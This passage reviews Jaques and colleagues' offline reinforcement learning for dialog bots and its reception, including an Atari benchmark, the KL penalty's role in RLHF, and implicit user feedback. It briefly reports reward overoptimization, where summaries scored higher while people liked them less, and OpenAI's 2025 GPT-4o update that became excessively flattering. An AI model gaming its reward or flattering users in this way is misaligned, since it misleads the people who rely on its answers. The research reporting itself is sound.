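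In a February 2020 doctoral thesis, *Social and affective machine learning*, Jaques concluded from experiments with people that implicit emotional signals are more effective than manual labels. Jaques and colleagues likewise claim "better performance" from signals such as sentiment in a summary of the 2020 paper on Jaques's website. The 2019 results give that conclusion some support for sentiment, but sentiment's advantage in total rating did not recur in the larger 2020 dataset.

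### CartPole and Acrobot

The remaining tests use CartPole and Acrobot, two standard reinforcement learning exercises that involve no conversation. In CartPole, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and in Acrobot, it swings a jointed arm until the tip reaches a certain height. The revised preprint by Jaques and colleagues had already mentioned tests on tasks of this kind.

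For these tests, Jaques and colleagues first trained an ordinary Q-learning program that could act and learn from the results. They saved its experience and used it to train both a prior model and the offline methods. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different random seeds, under four conditions:

- **Full buffer:** the offline methods learned from all 20,000 recorded steps, including the early, clumsy ones.
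- **Concurrent:** they saw a moving window of 1,000 steps, in the order in which the original program had experienced them.
- **Expert demonstrator:** they saw only the last 10,000 steps, from after the original program had typically mastered the task.
- **Noisy demonstrator:** the original program had a 30% chance of acting at random at each step.

The researchers report that WOP beat Batch Q, DBCQ, the program that had generated the data, and simple imitation of that data. Imitation did badly when the data contained poor actions, because it copied them. Batch Q failed on expert data, which covers few of the situations that a less skilled program gets into. DBCQ did at least as well as imitation and Batch Q, but noisy data worsened its results because it picks from actions drawn from the prior model.

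However, the setup made things harder for DBCQ, which drew two candidate actions at each step. CartPole has only two actions, and both draws often produce the same one. If the prior model gives one action a probability of 0.9, the draws include both actions only 18% of the time, and the other 82% of the time DBCQ has only one action available. More draws would have let it depart further from bad data. WOP, by contrast, had separate settings for the two parts of its KL penalty, and the researchers used Ψ-learning for CartPole and ordinary Q-learning for Acrobot.

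These tasks have so few actions that they are also a poor test of how WOP copes with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. They are more useful for separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward. In CartPole, the reward measures exactly what the designer wants, a pole that stays up, and WOP improved on the program that supplied its data. In conversation, the rewards were guesses about what people enjoy, and users judged the model worse after WOP training. This suggests the rewards were a large part of the problem, though the dialogue bots also had a much harder task and far too little data for it.

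## Reception and later work

Much of the attention went to the 2019 preprint rather than the EMNLP paper. The preprint came out sixteen months earlier, when offline reinforcement learning and the training of language models on human feedback were both in early development, and influential papers in both areas cite it. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists it beside work on robots as an illustration of "the power of such an approach". This description is generous, since users had preferred the dialog model before the offline training.

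Some researchers kept citing the preprint after the conference paper appeared. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) cites the preprint, while *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023), on chatbots that carry out tasks for users, cites the 2020 conference paper.

### A test on Atari games

In October 2019, a year before the EMNLP paper, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues published the most direct outside test, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which ran the preprint's full method on nine Atari video games. Scott Fujimoto had also led the work on BCQ, a competing method, but the benchmark used the same data and very little tuning for every algorithm.

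The team first trained an ordinary Q-learning program for 10 million steps. They then recorded it playing for another 10 million, with some random moves mixed in, and trained each offline method on the recording.

They also wrote a new version of BCQ for problems with a fixed list of actions. A network learns to imitate the recorded play, and the program may choose an action only if the network gives it more than 30% of the most probable action's probability. Among the actions that pass, it takes the one with the highest Q-value. In the earlier three-word example, with prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the cutoff would be 0.18, so the third word would be excluded however high its estimated Q-value. The cutoff also applies inside the Bellman target, so training never uses inflated values for excluded actions.

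This version of BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only played as well as the program that had supplied the data did without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to "robust imitation".

KL-control often started well and then failed while its value estimates kept falling. It played well in Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have prevented the collapse, but conclude that the method is not robust to changes in its settings or task.

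One setting looks especially suspicious. The benchmark used the same c = 2 and the same five dropout passes as the dialog work, but a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.5. Taking the lowest of five passes pushes each estimate of future value down by some amount b, and the update hands that reduction on to earlier steps. The total reduction comes to

γb / (1 − γ)

This is b when γ is 0.5 and 99b when γ is 0.99. A small amount of pessimism that is harmless in dialog could therefore overwhelm the value estimates in a long game. This explanation was not tested in the benchmark, but it is consistent with the estimates falling instead of rising.

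Fujimoto and colleagues also called the version of BCQ that Jaques's group had outperformed "naïve". Thirteen months later, Jaques and colleagues published the same kind of comparison at EMNLP and presented DBCQ as a discrete version of a "state-of-the-art" technique. They did not cite Fujimoto's benchmark or mention that a stronger discrete BCQ existed.

The dialog researchers still have a reasonable case. Fujimoto had approved DBCQ. KL-control also loses its main advantage in Atari, which is a prior model trained on far more text than the recorded conversations contain. In the games, the prior could only imitate the same noisy play that the method was trying to improve on. And BCQ always takes the top action, which suits a game better than a chat, where a bot would give the same reply whenever the same conversation came up.

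Jaques and colleagues had said that the network that adjusts candidate actions, which their version of BCQ lacked, might be critical, but the benchmark's BCQ won without it. The more important difference is probably that the benchmark's version uses a cutoff instead of random draws from the prior. Neither paper tests that version on the recorded conversations, which would have been the fair test.

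### The link to RLHF

The preprint had more influence on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's outputs and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Three OpenAI papers developed RLHF for language models:

- Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style, and to summarise text.
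- Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts.
- Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and a wide range of requests, and called the result InstructGPT.

All three use essentially the same reward:

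r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's output, and ρ is the model before reinforcement learning. On average, the second term equals β times the KL divergence from ρ. Multiplying the WOP objective by c gives r − c · KL, so the two objectives are the same, with β in place of c.

The OpenAI researchers cite Jaques's work as follows:

| Work | Jaques papers cited | What for |
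|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2017 work and 2019 preprint | The KL penalty; also rewards from music theory (2017) and implicit preferences in dialog (2019) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2019 preprint | The KL penalty; human feedback in dialog |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two 2017 papers | Rewards that a program computes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2019 preprint | Human feedback in dialog |

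None of them cites the EMNLP paper. The first two came out before it, but Ouyang and colleagues could have cited it instead of the preprint. They describe their KL penalty without mentioning Jaques and say they are following Stiennon and colleagues.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds one of Jaques's fellowships, credits Jaques in its biography, *Natasha Jaques*, with "foundational techniques" for RLHF, developed during a doctorate at MIT. This is fair for the KL penalty, since Ziegler and colleagues write that they are "following" Jaques's 2017 and 2019 work when they introduce it. But there were precedents, and Jaques and colleagues mention a 2008 dialog system that used supervised learning to keep conversations close to its training data.

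On the podcast Talk RL in 2023, Jaques called the reward model a key difference between the paper's approach and OpenAI's, and credited it to earlier OpenAI work on learning from human preferences. Jaques's group had rewards only for the replies in their records, while a reward model can score any number of new replies. Jaques thought this was why OpenAI's approach scaled well.

When a WOP bot comes to favour a reply that nobody has seen, no new evidence corrects that preference. In RLHF, the model writes replies during training and the reward model scores the actual text, though its scores may be wrong. A program could also have scored newly written replies for repetition and the other features of the bot's own text, but offline Q-learning did not use such scores.

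WOP and RLHF both use a KL penalty because estimates are less reliable far from the data they were learned from. In WOP, the penalty keeps the bot away from words whose Q-values have little data behind them. In RLHF, it keeps the model near the kind of output that people compared, where the reward model is more likely to be right.

### Was the shortage of data to blame?

The OpenAI results also cast some doubt on Jaques and colleagues' view that limited data was much of the reason the 2020 bots disappointed users. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to produce story continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful writing and 86% for descriptive writing. For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts, fewer than the 45,179 exchanges in the 2020 dialog data. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's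 output to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The dialog data is weaker than these counts suggest. For each of the 33,000 prompts, a trained contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons, while a recorded exchange gives one reaction from someone who was not trying to judge anything. The starting models also differed greatly in size. VHRED has 76.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million and the smallest InstructGPT has 1.3 billion. Continuing a story for 24 tokens is also much easier than holding a conversation.

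A lack of data is at best a partial explanation, since the weak signal in each exchange and the small starting model probably mattered too.

Even with better feedback, optimizing a reward too heavily could still make results worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against one reward model, using different KL penalties. People liked the summaries more after light training, but with heavier training their preference fell while the predicted score kept rising, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human judgement. On Talk RL, Jaques wondered whether the same thing had happened to the dialog bots. The comparison seems apt, although those bots had hand-written rewards and no reward model to overfit.

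The InstructGPT paper also includes the kind of safety measurement that the 2020 paper lacks, one that shows how much the training helped. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts designed to draw out toxic text, using both an automatic classifier and human raters. The gains were modest. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

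### A later theory of the penalty

The penalty worked before researchers had a widely shared account of why. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offered one. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility and updates it on evidence. Here the original language model π₀ supplies the prior for each text x, and the reward acts as the evidence:

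π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the rule used in the earlier three-word example, applied to whole texts, with β in place of c.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite the 2019 preprint for an example in dialog. They argue that collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. If one greeting scored slightly higher than every other, a policy that only maximised reward would never use the others.

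In theory, KL-control should preserve the variety of the original model, but the diversity ratings showed that it did so only partly in the 2020 study. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may be a bad one because the reward leaves out something people care about, or training may fail to reach a good target. The 2020 bots probably had both problems, since their rewards were weighted by hand and their Q-values were learned from limited data.

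The formula also implies that a penalty for bad language would have had only a weak effect. With c = 2, taking one point off the reward of an offensive reply multiplies its odds relative to an inoffensive one by exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Making those odds a hundred times smaller would take a penalty of about 9.2 points. For rules that allow no exceptions, Korbak and colleagues suggest a different target distribution, which gives every text containing a curse word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This would suit the 2020 paper's aim of preventing harm better than another weighted reward, but like the profanity filter, it would miss harm expressed in polite language.

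It is less clear how much an explicit penalty adds in practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The evidence comes from experiments in which the penalty raised the score the model was trained on but not the true reward.

The 2020 results suggest the opposite for offline Q-learning, since the bots trained with the KL penalty beat the other trained bots even after Jaques and colleagues had picked the best of three stopping points for each. But they did not stop training the bots at equal distances from the prior model. For the two KL-control bots, they chose the stopping points at 1,600 and 1,800 of 2,000 passes through the data. A Batch Q bot might have done much better if they had stopped training it much earlier, before it had moved far from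 the prior model.

### What became of implicit feedback

Later work on RLHF adopted the KL penalty but relied on people's deliberate comparisons. On the Talk RL podcast, Jaques still favored learning from signals that people give in ordinary use, because they take no extra effort to collect and few users bother to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Jaques acknowledged possible bias, having worked on this approach.

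The signals Jaques proposed in 2023 were better than those in the 2020 paper because they reflect a user's judgement of the answer more directly than a cheerful tone does. If a user rephrases the same request several times and then stops, the last answer was probably the useful one. If a user edits the model's text, the edit shows what was wrong with it. Jaques agreed with the podcast's host that sentiment is an imperfect guide, for instance when someone wants help writing something scary.

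Jaques also said that training on implicit signals had worked better than training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the group's own interface. The 2019 results partly support this claim, but the 2020 results offer little support for it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The episode makes the risk in the 2020 paper's implicit rewards look more serious, because a user's laughter or good mood is even further from a considered judgement than a click is. It was not a test of implicit signals, however, since clicks are explicit feedback.

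Rewarding a whole conversation might help, since flattery that pleases at first can become tiresome or harmful later. Jaques and colleagues recommended research on such long-term rewards and described reinforcement learning as the only way to maximise feedback "over the course of a conversation". But their own training used a discount of 0.5. If it applies at every word, as the paper's notation implies, a reward ten words ahead counts for about a thousandth of its value, and a user's reaction to the bot's next reply would barely affect training on the current one.

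Jaques recalled on Talk RL that the group spread the reward for each reply evenly over its words, which avoids the problem within a reply but not between replies. She said rewards discounted across the whole conversation had been "very difficult to optimize". The OpenAI papers avoided this difficulty by treating each output as a complete task. Stiennon and colleagues used no discount and ended each episode when the summary was finished.

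Jaques has since turned to studying how models affect their users. In a 2025 fellowship project described by Schmidt Sciences, Jaques aims to train AI that adapts to each person's needs while changing their behaviour as little as possible.
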